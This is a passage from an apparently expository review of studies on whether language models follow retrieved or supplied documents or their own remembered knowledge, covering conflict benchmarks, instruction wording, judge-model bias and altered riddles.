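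The models also differed. Those in the earlier study had been trained on many of the answers that the researchers then changed, whereas a chat model has had no such training. Xie and colleagues showed that changing the text is enough to make a model that had kept its original answer switch to the document's, and Longpre and colleagues had already shown that changing the training can have much the same effect. These findings are compatible because they describe different models with different documents, and neither gives a general rate at which language models follow what they read.

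### How wrong the document is, and how sure the model was

These scores treat all false answers alike, so a drug dose that is a fifth too high counts the same as one that is ten times too high, though the second should look far more suspicious. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied the size of the error, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and dates, people and places from Wikipedia. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote each question from a real page.

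They then falsified the page to varying degrees, multiplying most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and shifting years by up to a century. They distorted names at three levels, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", the made-up "Bilgorn Grevalle", or "Blob Lawnface".

The table gives results for six models as percentages of replies. The first three columns of figures cover cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong. The last column covers the reverse.

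| Model | Document wrong: gave its answer | Document wrong: kept own answer | Document wrong: neither | Document right: gave its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

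Every model followed true documents more often than false ones, so none simply copied whatever it was given. This is partly because the models adopted a document's answer less often the further it was from the truth. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus adopted false answers about 30% less often than GPT-4o.

The model's confidence in its own answer also partly explains whether it follows the document. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and Wu and colleagues averaged these probabilities over the answer the model gave without the document. The higher the average, the less often the model switched to the document's answer. The drop varied by subject and was at most 4.5 percentage points for each 10-point rise in the average.

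Wu and colleagues tried a rule that compares the model's answers with and without the document and keeps the one with higher confidence relative to the model's usual confidence in that condition. The rule raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%.

Following a false document counts as an error in this evaluation, so Claude Opus had the best result. A user who had asked for answers from the document alone would rank the models differently, because Claude Opus gave the document's answer less than a third of the time when the document was wrong.

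These figures partly reflect the wording of the prompt, which was based on those of LangChain and LlamaIndex. Their standard wording favors the document. GPT-4 followed the document less when Wu and colleagues encouraged it to use its own judgment.

### Real documents

People usually use retrieval to correct a model's mistakes, but all of these experiments include cases where the model is right and the document is false. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) called this setting unrealistic and instead tested cases where the model is wrong and the document is right. They asked a model questions from six existing datasets without a document, then kept only those where it gave a wrong answer that the document contradicted. Then they asked again with the real, unedited document. In one example,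 the model had answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the document reported cholera.

The models almost never repeated their mistakes after reading the document. Across the six collections, Llama 2 7B repeated its original wrong answer in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the company Mistral, in 0.1% to 6.2%. On average, both gave the correct answer about 77% of the time and a new wrong answer about 21% of the time, roughly ten times as often as they repeated the old one.

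The study shows that, in ordinary use with a good document, models rarely refuse outright to update. But the low rates are not enough to conclude that swapped names had misled earlier researchers. A wrong answer is often a guess, and the results of Wu and colleagues suggest that a model gives up a guess more readily than something it knows well. The prompt also told the models to extract the answer directly from the context, which is a mild form of the instruction to ignore what they know.

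In the few cases where a model failed to update its answer, Kortukov and colleagues found that the document often contained the old answer in some other role. For example, a model had answered "Beyoncé" when asked who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show, and the document names Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama 2 7B, the old answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all documents, depending on the collection, but in 33% to 88% of those where the model failed to update.

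Two experiments tested whether the old answer was causing the failures. Masking it in the documents cut Llama 2 7B's failures on Natural Questions from 1.4% to 0.7%. Placing it after the document, labeled "Unrelated text", raised failures on the same questions to 12.5%. Some of that increase may be distraction, since a short phrase just before the question is easy to copy whether or not the model remembers it. Adding a different wrong answer in the same place would help separate the effect of memory from that of distraction. The masking result is harder to explain as distraction, though the effect is small.

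Even these documents were unusually good, because each one contained the answer. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collected text that search engines actually return. They searched Google and Bing for 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and had people judge whether the best passages supported or refuted each claim. About half of the passages did not clearly do either. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, then judged each claim as true, false or undecided, with and without the passage.

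They scored the change in the model's probabilities instead of its final answer. Let $P(t)$ be the probability of a verdict $t$ without the passage, and $P(t \mid E)$ the probability with it. The rescaled change is

$$\Delta P(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(t \mid E) - P(t)}{1 - P(t)} & \text{if the probability rises or stays the same} \\[2ex] \dfrac{P(t \mid E) - P(t)}{P(t)} & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

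so a change counts as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. The score is the average of the three changes, with the sign reversed for the two verdicts that the passage speaks against. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the model's probability for "false" rises from 0.4 to 0.7, while "true" falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and "undecided" stays at 0.1. The changes are 0.5, −0.6 and 0, and the score is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0) / 3, or about 0.37. A negative score means that the passage moved the model away from what the passage supports, which Hagström and colleagues call context-repulsion.

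Passages that refuted a claim often got negative scores when they came from two artificial collections, but rarely when they were real. Passages that supported a claim, by contrast, moved the models less when they were real. One of the artificial collections came from Xie and colleagues, so two small models judging claims were moving away from the kind of passage that larger models had accepted in a multiple-choice test. The result evidently depends on the model and the form of the question as well as on the passage.

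Hagström and colleagues also looked for properties of a passage that would predict its influence. Length, readability and overlap with the claim all correlated weakly with the score on real passages. The passage's source was more informative. For example, passages that refuted a claim swayed both models more when they came from fact-checking sites, perhaps because such pages discuss the claim directly and in assertive language.

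### Documents that don't contain the answer

If half of what a search returns doesn't settle the question, it also matters what a model does with a document that neither contradicts nor supports its remembered answer. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT a single irrelevant passage along with questions for which it had a remembered answer, it gave that answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "Uncertain" 72% of the time. Llama 2 7B did worse, picking an option drawn from the irrelevant passage in 92.4% of cases.

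Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, found a similar effect when the model needed both the supplied text and its own knowledge to answer. In their simplest example, the model is told that a character called Z-man was born on Earth and asked for the shape of the planet he was born on, so it has to add that the Earth is round. In the main tests, they supplied facts about invented biological species, having checked beforehand that each model knew the other facts it needed.

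GPT-4o said it didn't know the answer to 36% of these questions without the supplied facts and 60% with them, even though it had everything it needed only when the facts were supplied. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figure rose from 24% to 63%. For OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, it fell from 66% to 46%. The prompt asked all three models to combine the supplied information with their own knowledge.

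So merely including a document can keep a model from using its memory, even when the user wants it to. That helps a user who wants answers only from the document, but it can make the model too cautious under the support-level reading, which allows common knowledge, such as the fact that the Earth is round.

### A single sentence, and a model that has already answered

Most of these models are now old. In *Three Regimes* (May 2026), Jeripity Venkata tested five newer ones on 450 questions from PopQA. Each prompt was just one false sentence, such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter", followed by the question.

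Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer stated in the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. DeepSeek V3 did so about 96% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick about 85%. A bare assertion was enough, without invented evidence or elaborate prose. One plausible reason is that people who write a statement before asking about it usually want it taken as given. The models may have been following that convention without necessarily judging the sentence true.

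In another condition, the conversation began with the same question and the model's own earlier answer. The user then wrote that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. Jeripity Venkata also tried a shorter version, in which the user only reported the model's earlier answer in a single message.

| Model | User reports the model's answer | Model's answer is in the conversation |
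|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.2% | 53.4% |

The figures are the share of questions on which the model gave the false sentence's answer. An answer in the model's own turn affected Claude and GPT-5.5 much more than the user's report of that answer. DeepSeek's figure is low partly because about a quarter of its replies in that condition hedged and gave neither answer. Gemini's results hardly changed.

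Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that stating an answer makes the model's trained knowledge compete with the document. The earlier answer is now in the prompt along with the document, so a simpler explanation might be that the model prefers the statement attributed to itself, for consistency. Kortukov and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues in their tests with passages on both sides, also found that models keep an old answer more often when it appears in the prompt.

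But consistency alone can't explain the effect of fame. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions into three equal groups by how many people read the Wikipedia page of the film, person or other subject. The model's earlier answer was in the conversation in every group, but Claude switched to the false answer on 95.3% of the obscure subjects and 71.7% of the famous ones. The rate fell from 94.6% to 71.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6% to 53.8% for Llama, but by only 1.5 points for Gemini.

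When the models were given only the single sentence, the subject's fame made little difference except for Llama, which followed the sentence on 94.7% of obscure subjects and 72.0% of famous ones. Xie and colleagues had seen the same tendency with passages on both sides, where GPT-4 kept its answer about 80% of the time on the most popular subjects. This is probably because training text repeats well-known facts more often, so the model produces them with more confidence. But false documents about famous subjects are also easier to recognize. Some of the wrong answers were absurd, and Llama rejected a king who lived around 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. These results therefore don't show whether a model kept its answer because its memory was strong or because it had good reason to doubt the sentence.

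The high rates for the lone sentence also need some care, because the models often didn't know the correct answer. Without any document, Claude answered 52% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek about 40%, and Jeripity Venkata did not remove the questions they got wrong. Still, Claude followed the sentence on 98.7% of the famous subjects, where its knowledge should have been best.

That leaves very little room for an instruction to raise the rate in this setting. An effect would be easier to detect where the baseline is lower, such as in a long conversation, with a famous fact, or with a document that also mentions the old answer.

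### Products that are supposed to stay within documents

Commercial research tools have all of these difficulties at once. Their documents are long, the search may return the wrong ones, and the answer is usually several sentences rather than a name. The 2024 study *Hallucination-Free?* tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search a legal database before answering. Each gave a false or misgrounded response to between 17% and 33% of queries.

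These numbers are closer to the support-level reading than any result from the conflict experiments, because the auditors checked whether the cited sources supported what the tool wrote. But they don't measure it directly, since a misgrounded response can still reproduce its source faithfully.

The numbers also don't measure how often a tool drew on memory. If a tool attributes to a court a conclusion that isn't in the cited opinion, the model may have remembered another case, misread this one, or made the conclusion up. To find out, an auditor would have to ask the same model the same question without the documents and see whether it made the same claim. Outsiders generally can't do that with a commercial product because they can't turn off its search. Even a match would not be conclusive, because a model can make the same bad guess twice.

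The experiments on real documents suggest that memory may be a smaller problem than other errors. Kortukov and colleagues found about ten wrong new answers for every case in which the model kept its old answer, and Longpre and colleagues had earlier found answers that came from neither memory nor the passage. But these experiments used short factual questions, and a tool that writes whole paragraphs has many more chances to add something from memory.

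In an audit, the strongest sign that a model used its memory is a specific, true claim that isn't in the documents, since a misreading would rarely produce one by luck. Auditors who count only false statements would miss it. They also can't tell from outputs alone whether a model remembered a fact that is also in the documents.

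## Experiments that change only the instruction

Experiments that change only the instruction, with the same document and question, give the most direct evidence on the answer-level reading. A few are also relevant to the support-level reading. They don't test the ignorance-level reading, because none of them includes a model that never learned the facts.

### Asking what Bob thinks

In an early comparison from 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested five prompts on a version of GPT-3.5, using passages with swapped names. The first prompt had only the passage and the question. The second added "based on the given text" to the question, and the third opened with a short instruction to read the passage and answer. The fourth presented the passage as a speaker's words, beginning with "Bob said" and asking for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The fifth combined the third prompt's instruction with the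 fourth's wording.

| Prompt | Passage's answer | Remembered answer | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 59.0% | 32.1% | 35.2% |
| "based on the given text" | 71.9% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Short instruction | 74.2% | 16.0% | 17.7% |
| Bob's opinion | 79.4% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| Bob's opinion and instruction | 79.1% | 7.9% | 9.1% |

Adding five words to the prompt reduced the number of remembered answers by more than half, and the prompts that mentioned Bob reduced it further. In one example, the edited passage named "Bosco" as the performer at the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. The model answered "Lady Gaga" to the first three prompts and "Bosco" to the two that mentioned Bob. The passage still mentioned the performer's album *Joanne*, which is Lady Gaga's. Swapping names tends to leave clues like this.

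Zhou and colleagues reason that a factual question usually has one right answer, which the model can recall, while opinions differ from person to person, so the model has to look at what the person said. But the Bob prompt also changes the question. "Lady Gaga" is the true answer to who performed, but not to who performed in Bob's opinion, so the model no longer has to say anything it has reason to think false. The wording closely resembles the "According to $P$" test for attribution, which may make it useful to developers. But the prompt gives weaker evidence that a model can ignore what it knows, because it removes much of the need to do so.

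Worked examples in the prompt had an even larger effect. With up to 16 examples based on false passages, the memorization ratio fell to 7.0% for the plain prompt and 3.0% for the Bob prompt with the instruction. Examples based on true passages raised the plain prompt's ratio from 35.2% to 53.3%, probably because memory and passage agree in a true example, so it doesn't show the model which one to use.

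The gains weren't uniform. When the task was to identify how two people or organizations in a text were related, adding "based on the given text" to the prompt slightly raised GPT-3.5's memorization ratio, from 22.5% to 24.6%. The best prompt without examples lowered it only to 15.9%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested about 50 multiple-choice questions whose retrieved documents didn't contain the answer. The model correctly chose "I don't know" for 30.6% of them with the plain prompt and 87.8% with the prompt that used both Bob and the instruction. It still answered every question whose documents did contain the answer.

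### The same sentence under opposite instructions

The newer models Jeripity Venkata tested followed a lone false sentence nearly every time without any instruction. To see what an instruction added, he tested five of them on 100 of these items under two opposite instructions. One was to answer only from the document, and it included the sentence "Do not use any prior knowledge." The other was to use the model's own knowledge instead of the document, and it included a warning that the document might contain errors.

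Under the first instruction, the published context-following rate was 100% for all five models. Under the second, it ranged from 6% to 71%.

These rates evidently exclude replies that gave neither answer, because the separate figures for obscure and famous subjects include those replies and add up to lower totals. Combining the two sets of figures gives the following counts for the second instruction.

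| Told to use its own knowledge | Published rate | Document's answer | Remembered answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 | 26 | 11 |

Some of the "neither" replies are probably the models' own mistakes, since they often didn't know the correct answers to these questions.

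Claude and GPT-5.5 each gave the document's answer on 5 of 100 items when told to use their own knowledge, and on nearly all of them when told to use the document. The false sentence was in the prompt both times, so the wording around it must have caused this large change in answers, which is the effect the answer-level reading requires. Some of the effect may come from the warning about errors, which gives the model a reason to distrust the document as well as an order to disregard it.

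This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the "only the document" instruction on its own, because most of the models had little room to improve. Llama's results are the most informative. Without an instruction, Llama gave the document's answer for 72% of the famous subjects in the larger set of 450 questions. With the instruction, every model gave the document's answer for at least 91% of the items in each group, even counting "neither" replies as failures. The two conditions did not use all the same items, but the instruction probably reduced Llama's reliance on memory.

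A model with a perfect score on 100 items could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The scoring was also lenient, because a program checked only whether each reply contained the expected name. A reply that gave the document's answer and then corrected it might count as following the document, even though a user who wanted only the document's contents would object to the correction.

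A subject's fame mattered only under the second instruction, which told the models to use their memory, because they remember less about obscure subjects. DeepSeek still gave the document's answer for 76.5% of obscure subjects and 39.4% of famous ones, and Llama did so for 55.9% and 27.3%.

### Whole passages and five tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues found that models were much less likely to follow a similar instruction. They used questions for which existing sources support more than one answer, and first established each model's own answer. They then paired each question with one of several passages. One supported the model's answer, and another made a plausible case for a different answer. GPT-4o produced a third by rewriting the first to support an implausible answer.

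For example, a model might attribute the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to ejected boulders. A plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity caused them, and an implausible one is that a dance party of tiny aliens caused them.

The same passages appeared in five tasks. In the copying task, the model had to extract the sentence that answered the question. In the document-only task, it had to answer from the passage without outside knowledge, and in the memory-only task it had to disregard the passage. In the fourth task, it had to combine the passage with its own knowledge, and in the fifth it received two conflicting passages and had to give an answer that reflected both. Except in the copying task, the model wrote an explanation and chose from four options.

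The table shows five open models' scores on the document-only and copying tasks. The document-only score is the percentage of correct choices, and the copying score measures how much the extracted text overlaps with an acceptable sentence.

| Model | Document only: agreeing | Document only: plausible contradiction | Document only: implausible contradiction | Copying: agreeing | Copying: implausible contradiction |
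|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 76.7 | 85.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 67.4 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 75.1 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 78.4 | 81.2 |

Every model scored lower on the document-only task when the passage contradicted what the model already knew. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradictions than on agreeing passages. Sun and colleagues call this the largest gap, but they report gaps of 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 36 for Qwen2.5-7B. Their broader point stands, since GPT-5.2 still had a large gap despite being far more capable than the small open models.

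Copying barely got worse, and all five open models copied better from the implausible passages than from those that agreed with what they already knew. Sun and colleagues suggest that a strange claim is easier to pick out. So the models could usually find the relevant sentence, and most errors came in turning it into an answer.

The opposite instruction, to use only memory, often failed too, especially when the model was shown a credible passage that contradicted what it remembered. Under this instruction, GPT-5.2 chose the remembered answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible.

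Part of the document-only gap may come from the model misreading the passage, not from memory overriding it. A model that misreads the passage can still score a point from memory when the two agree, but it loses the point when they disagree. The gap is still evidence that memory affects the answers, but it doesn't show that the model understood the passage and then went against it.

### Stronger wording and repetition

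Sun and colleagues tested instructions of three strengths on Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B. The weak version began "Try to answer based on", the neutral one "Answer the question based only on", and the strong one "You MUST strictly and exclusively use".

Mistral's average across the tasks rose slightly, from 46.5 with the neutral wording to 49.5 with the strong wording, while OLMo's fell from 44.5 to 30.8. On the document-only task, Mistral's scores on contradicting passages fell with the strong wording, from 57.5 to 53.9 on plausible passages and from 57.9 to 54.2 on implausible ones.

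Sun and colleagues conclude that the differences between kinds of passage stayed the same whatever the wording. Their figures for Mistral's document-only task don't support this. Mistral scored between 44 and 46 on agreeing passages in this test, lower than on contradicting ones, while in the main experiment it scored 65.3 on agreeing passages and far less on the others. Something besides the strength of the instruction must have changed between the two experiments. So the test doesn't rule out that better wording would close the gap, though it gives no reason to expect that capital letters would.

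Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage worked better than adding an explanation of why its answer was right. They compared the original version of each plausible contradiction with one that added an explanation and one that repeated the original until it was about as long as the explained version. Explanations usually helped on the document-only task, raising Qwen2.5-14B's score from 70.2 to 85.5 and Mistral's from 28.5 to 42.2. They also made the passage harder to disregard, and Qwen's memory-only score fell from 25.7 to 4.1. Repetition did about as well or better on the document-only task and lowered memory-only scores less.

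Repetition is a drawback when a user wants more than one side. In the task with two conflicting passages, repeating the contradicting one raised the share of errors in which the model gave only that passage's answer from 23.1% to 48.1%. The same tendency helps a user who wants only the document's answer. Repetition adds no argument or evidence in that case, so its effect is hard to explain as persuasion.

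### Rewriting false data

Choosing an answer is a narrow test, because many users want whole sentences that stay within a source. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested this with small sets of facts, each written as a subject, a relation and an object. They started with true facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, then made false versions by swapping in other real names and values, and fictional versions by swapping in invented ones. Nine open models then turned each set into one or two sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a language of eastern Germany with about 25,000 speakers.

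The prompt told the models to use only the given information and to preserve every date and number. An automatic judge scored the results from 1 to 5, taking off points for unsupported claims, omissions and changed relationships. This scoring is close to the support-level reading, although omissions wouldn't count against a model under that reading.

Sentences based on false facts scored only 0.049 points lower on average than sentences based on the matching true facts. The penalty for fictional facts was 0.030, so most of the difference also appeared when the models had nothing relevant to remember. The two largest models averaged 4.94 on true facts and 4.92 on false ones.

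Kochelka and colleagues then added a paragraph telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative, even if it contradicted what they knew, and not to correct it or add a disclaimer. The average score changed by −0.012, and nearly half of the outputs matched the earlier ones word for word. Individual models varied more, with Llama 4 Scout's score falling by 0.188 and that of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, rising by 0.121, but the largest changes came from formatting in Upper Sorbian. The original prompt already restricted the models to the given facts, so this result shows that repeating the restriction at greater length had almost no effect on average. It doesn't show how the models would have performed without any restriction.

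Many of these inputs may not have conflicted with anything the models had learned. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately chose local facts, and when they asked the models to classify inputs as true, false or fictional, accuracy ranged from 33% (chance) to 54%. But the two large models scored almost the same on inputs they had classified as false (4.92) as on those they had classified as true (4.94), so a model can apparently write out a statement faithfully even when it has classified that statement as false.

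In some cases, however, Llama 4 Scout clearly failed to follow the instruction. When the data placed the Battle of White Mountain in 2013, it wrote 1620, the real year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he hadn't been born yet. Such failures are easy to miss in an average over thousands of obscure facts.

### Graders that know the answer

The size of the penalty depended on which model judged the sentences. It was 0.049 when Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the judge, and 0.177, more than three times as large, when DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the same sentences. Someone who used only DeepSeek could have concluded that the writers were resisting false data, when much of the difference came from the judge.

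Kochelka and colleagues had good reason to prefer Kimi. After they finished adjusting the judge's prompt, they scored 108 outputs by hand and measured how well each model's scores agreed with theirs. They used weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kimi reached 0.71 and DeepSeek only 0.35. Claude Opus 5 did best at 0.755, but grading the whole collection with it would have cost too much.

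Kimi's scoring was biased too. On outputs that people had also scored, it gave higher scores than they did, by 0.35 points for true inputs and 0.16 points for false ones. This 0.19-point bias in favor of true inputs is about four times the penalty for false inputs found in Kimi's scores. The bias can't simply be subtracted from the penalty, because the hand-scored sample had an unusually high share of poor outputs. But it is large enough that the writers may have done no worse with false inputs than with true ones.

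Judge models are also supposed to ignore what they know. The prompt for Kimi and DeepSeek told them to treat every given fact as true, "even if it is nonsense in the real world". A judge that deducts points for a sentence that matches the given facts but is false in the real world fails to follow its instructions, as does a writer that corrects those facts.

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o, acting as the grader, marked a model's reply as incorrect because its advice was dangerous, although GPT-4o's prompt began with an instruction not to fact-check or rely on world knowledge. The question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home without a dentist, and the answer key was "Yes." The passage recommended sandpaper, chewing gum and motor oil. The reply repeated this advice, including the passage's opening claim that most tooth pain can be dealt with at home.

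On a sample of 50 replies, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on unweighted kappa, compared with 0.90 between the humans. With so few replies, that difference depends on a handful of judgments, and some of the disagreements may not come from what GPT-4o knew. But the difference is in the same direction as Kimi's bias, and such a bias matters to anyone who uses a model to mark answers against a key. It also matters for research on the support-level reading, because a biased judge can mark a faithful writer as unfaithful when the document is false. That research relies heavily on automatic judges because checking every claim by hand is slow.

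### Why the document-only results disagree

Models followed single sentences almost perfectly but lost many points on *Task Matters*. Judge bias can't explain this difference, because Jeripity Venkata scored replies by searching for names, and Sun and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers against a key. The difference must come from the tests themselves.

One difference is how much the model has to work out. A model can copy the answer from "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter", and models in *Task Matters* also copied well from false passages, but their scores fell when they had to interpret the passage. Interpretation alone doesn't seem to be enough to make models rely on memory again, since the larger models that Kochelka and colleagues tested rephrased and translated false facts with very few errors.

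Longer chains of reasoning are harder. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning*, built questions that link a table, a text and a network of facts, each with a false entry. In their example, the table lists London as the capital of France and the text puts London in the USA, so the model has to look up something about the USA to finish. GPT-5's final answer was right for 76.8% of such questions on average, but its written steps were right for only 52.5%. For OpenAI's o3, the figures were about 85% and 80%.

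Memory may have caused these errors, but so may the length and complexity of the questions, which each include about 8,000 tokens of material. Performance also varied with the order of the three sources, which is unrelated to what a model knows about France. To isolate the effect of memory, Chu and colleagues would need scores for the same questions with the original, true entries. Their results do show that a model can give a correct answer with incorrect steps, so it can satisfy the answer-level reading while its explanation fails the support-level one.

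Passage length may also contribute, because a passage, unlike a single sentence, can retain traces of the answer it used to support. GPT-4o made the implausible passages in *Task Matters* by rewriting ones that agreed with the model, so some of the original content may have survived. Two models checked that each new passage led to the new answer, which should have removed passages that still clearly supported the old one.

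The multiple-choice format seems a more likely cause. The remembered answer was usually one of the four options, and earlier experiments found that models keep an old answer more often when it appears in the prompt. If the document's answer was implausible, it also looked like the obviously wrong option that test writers add. Open questions have neither problem. Asking for an explanation before the choice may have given the model another chance to use what it knew.

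Some of the items were also poor tests of the instruction. One question asks for the most common occupation in Kodimunai, a fishing village. In the agreeing passage, "a significant number" of residents work in fishing. In the contradicting passage, "many" work in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering, which the answer key counts as correct. Neither passage establishes which occupation is the most common. The document-only prompt told the model not to make assumptions beyond what the passage stated, so a careful reader would decline to choose, but none of the four options allowed that. A model that picks fishing here may be using its memory, or it may have detected that the passage doesn't answer the question.

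It is unclear how many items have this defect. Sun and colleagues had people check 30 items for each of several models, and all passed, but the checkers may have applied a looser standard of support than the prompt required. Such flaws are especially likely in the plausible contradictions, which come from real sources that seldom contradict each other outright. They are a less convincing explanation for the implausible ones, because GPT-4o wrote those passages to fit its answers.

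The models also differ, since GPT-5.2 was tested only on passages and GPT-5.5 only on sentences. A fair comparison would give one model the same false claim as a sentence and as a passage, with and without answer options. It would also include matching passages about invented places. If the model did just as badly on those, the difficulty would come from the reading or the format rather than from memory.

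## Familiar problems with one detail changed

When a model answers "Paris" although its document says "London", it may have read the document correctly and given the remembered answer anyway. Prior knowledge could also cause the model to misread the text. If a prompt closely resembles a famous problem, the model may treat it as that problem and overlook what the user changed. Telling the model to rely only on the text might not help then, because it could be relying on its misreading.

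Researchers test for this by changing one detail of a well-known riddle, mathematics problem or image so that the usual answer becomes wrong. The changed problem or image takes the place of the document. Most of these tests score only the final answer, so they are relevant to the answer-level reading.

### Six eggs and five people

For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, a basket holds six eggs and six people each take one, yet one egg is still in the basket. The stock answer is that the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so the correct answer is that one egg was never taken.

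A model that gives the stock answer has solved the original riddle, about six people. That answer doesn't fit the altered riddle. If the fifth person took the basket with an egg still in it, only four eggs would have come out, and the basket would hold two.

Nine models answered each riddle ten times. On average, they got 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions right. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered versions, they treated the riddle as if it had a trick. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each original and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows five of the models.

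| Model | Originals recited almost exactly | Originals solved | Altered versions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. A recall score one standard deviation higher was associated with 24% lower odds of solving the altered version, equivalent to a drop from a 50% chance to about 43%. This suggests that memory of the specific riddle contributes to the errors, along with the general style of riddles. But Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved most of the altered versions, so a model can memorize a riddle and still solve an altered version.

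People who pose a question as a riddle usually want a clever answer, so a model that looks for a trick may be making a sensible guess. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether this riddle needed a clever answer. That is fair, but an instruction would correct a sensible guess more easily than a misreading. Their prompt asked only for one definitive answer and a short explanation, and they ran every model without extended reasoning. The results therefore show what models do by default, but not what they would do if told to take each question literally.

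A hundred adults showed the opposite pattern, solving 80.5% of the altered versions and 50.5% of the originals. But the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so the experiment compared models that knew many of the originals with people who mostly didn't. People who know the egg riddle might make the same mistake. Testing whether a model can perform as if it had never seen the riddles would require comparing it with a similar model that hadn't.

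### Redefined symbols and unfamiliar rules

Concern about this problem goes back to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) presents 11 datasets from the contest and suggests four causes for the decline, one of which is that models tend to repeat memorized text instead of following instructions in the prompt. A redefinition task might set π to 462 and ask for its first digit, while a memorized-phrase task might ask for a well-known proverb with a different last word. A larger model has learned the usual value and wording more thoroughly, which can make the new ones harder to produce.

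*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven tasks, accuracy fell as models grew and then rose again in the largest ones. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy on every task either followed this pattern or did not fall as models grew.

Newer models make similar mistakes on the altered riddles, and size alone has not prevented them. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 47% of the riddles.

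*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested language models on familiar tasks with changed rules. In base 9, for example, which has no digit 9, 27 + 15 is 43 instead of 42. The paper used 11 such tasks and tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, even when they reasoned step by step, though usually better than chance.

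The experiment also included a comprehension check, a simple question about the changed rule itself. For base 9, the check could ask which number follows 8. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so it generally understood the new rule but had trouble applying it.

A model might be bad at base-9 addition simply because base 9 is rare in training text, so its errors don't show that it fell back on the ordinary rule from memory. A researcher could test this by counting how many of the wrong answers match the base-10 sum. The accuracy figures are out of date because later models are much better at arithmetic, but the comprehension check is still a good way to find out where a model went wrong.

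### Conclusions that are hard to believe

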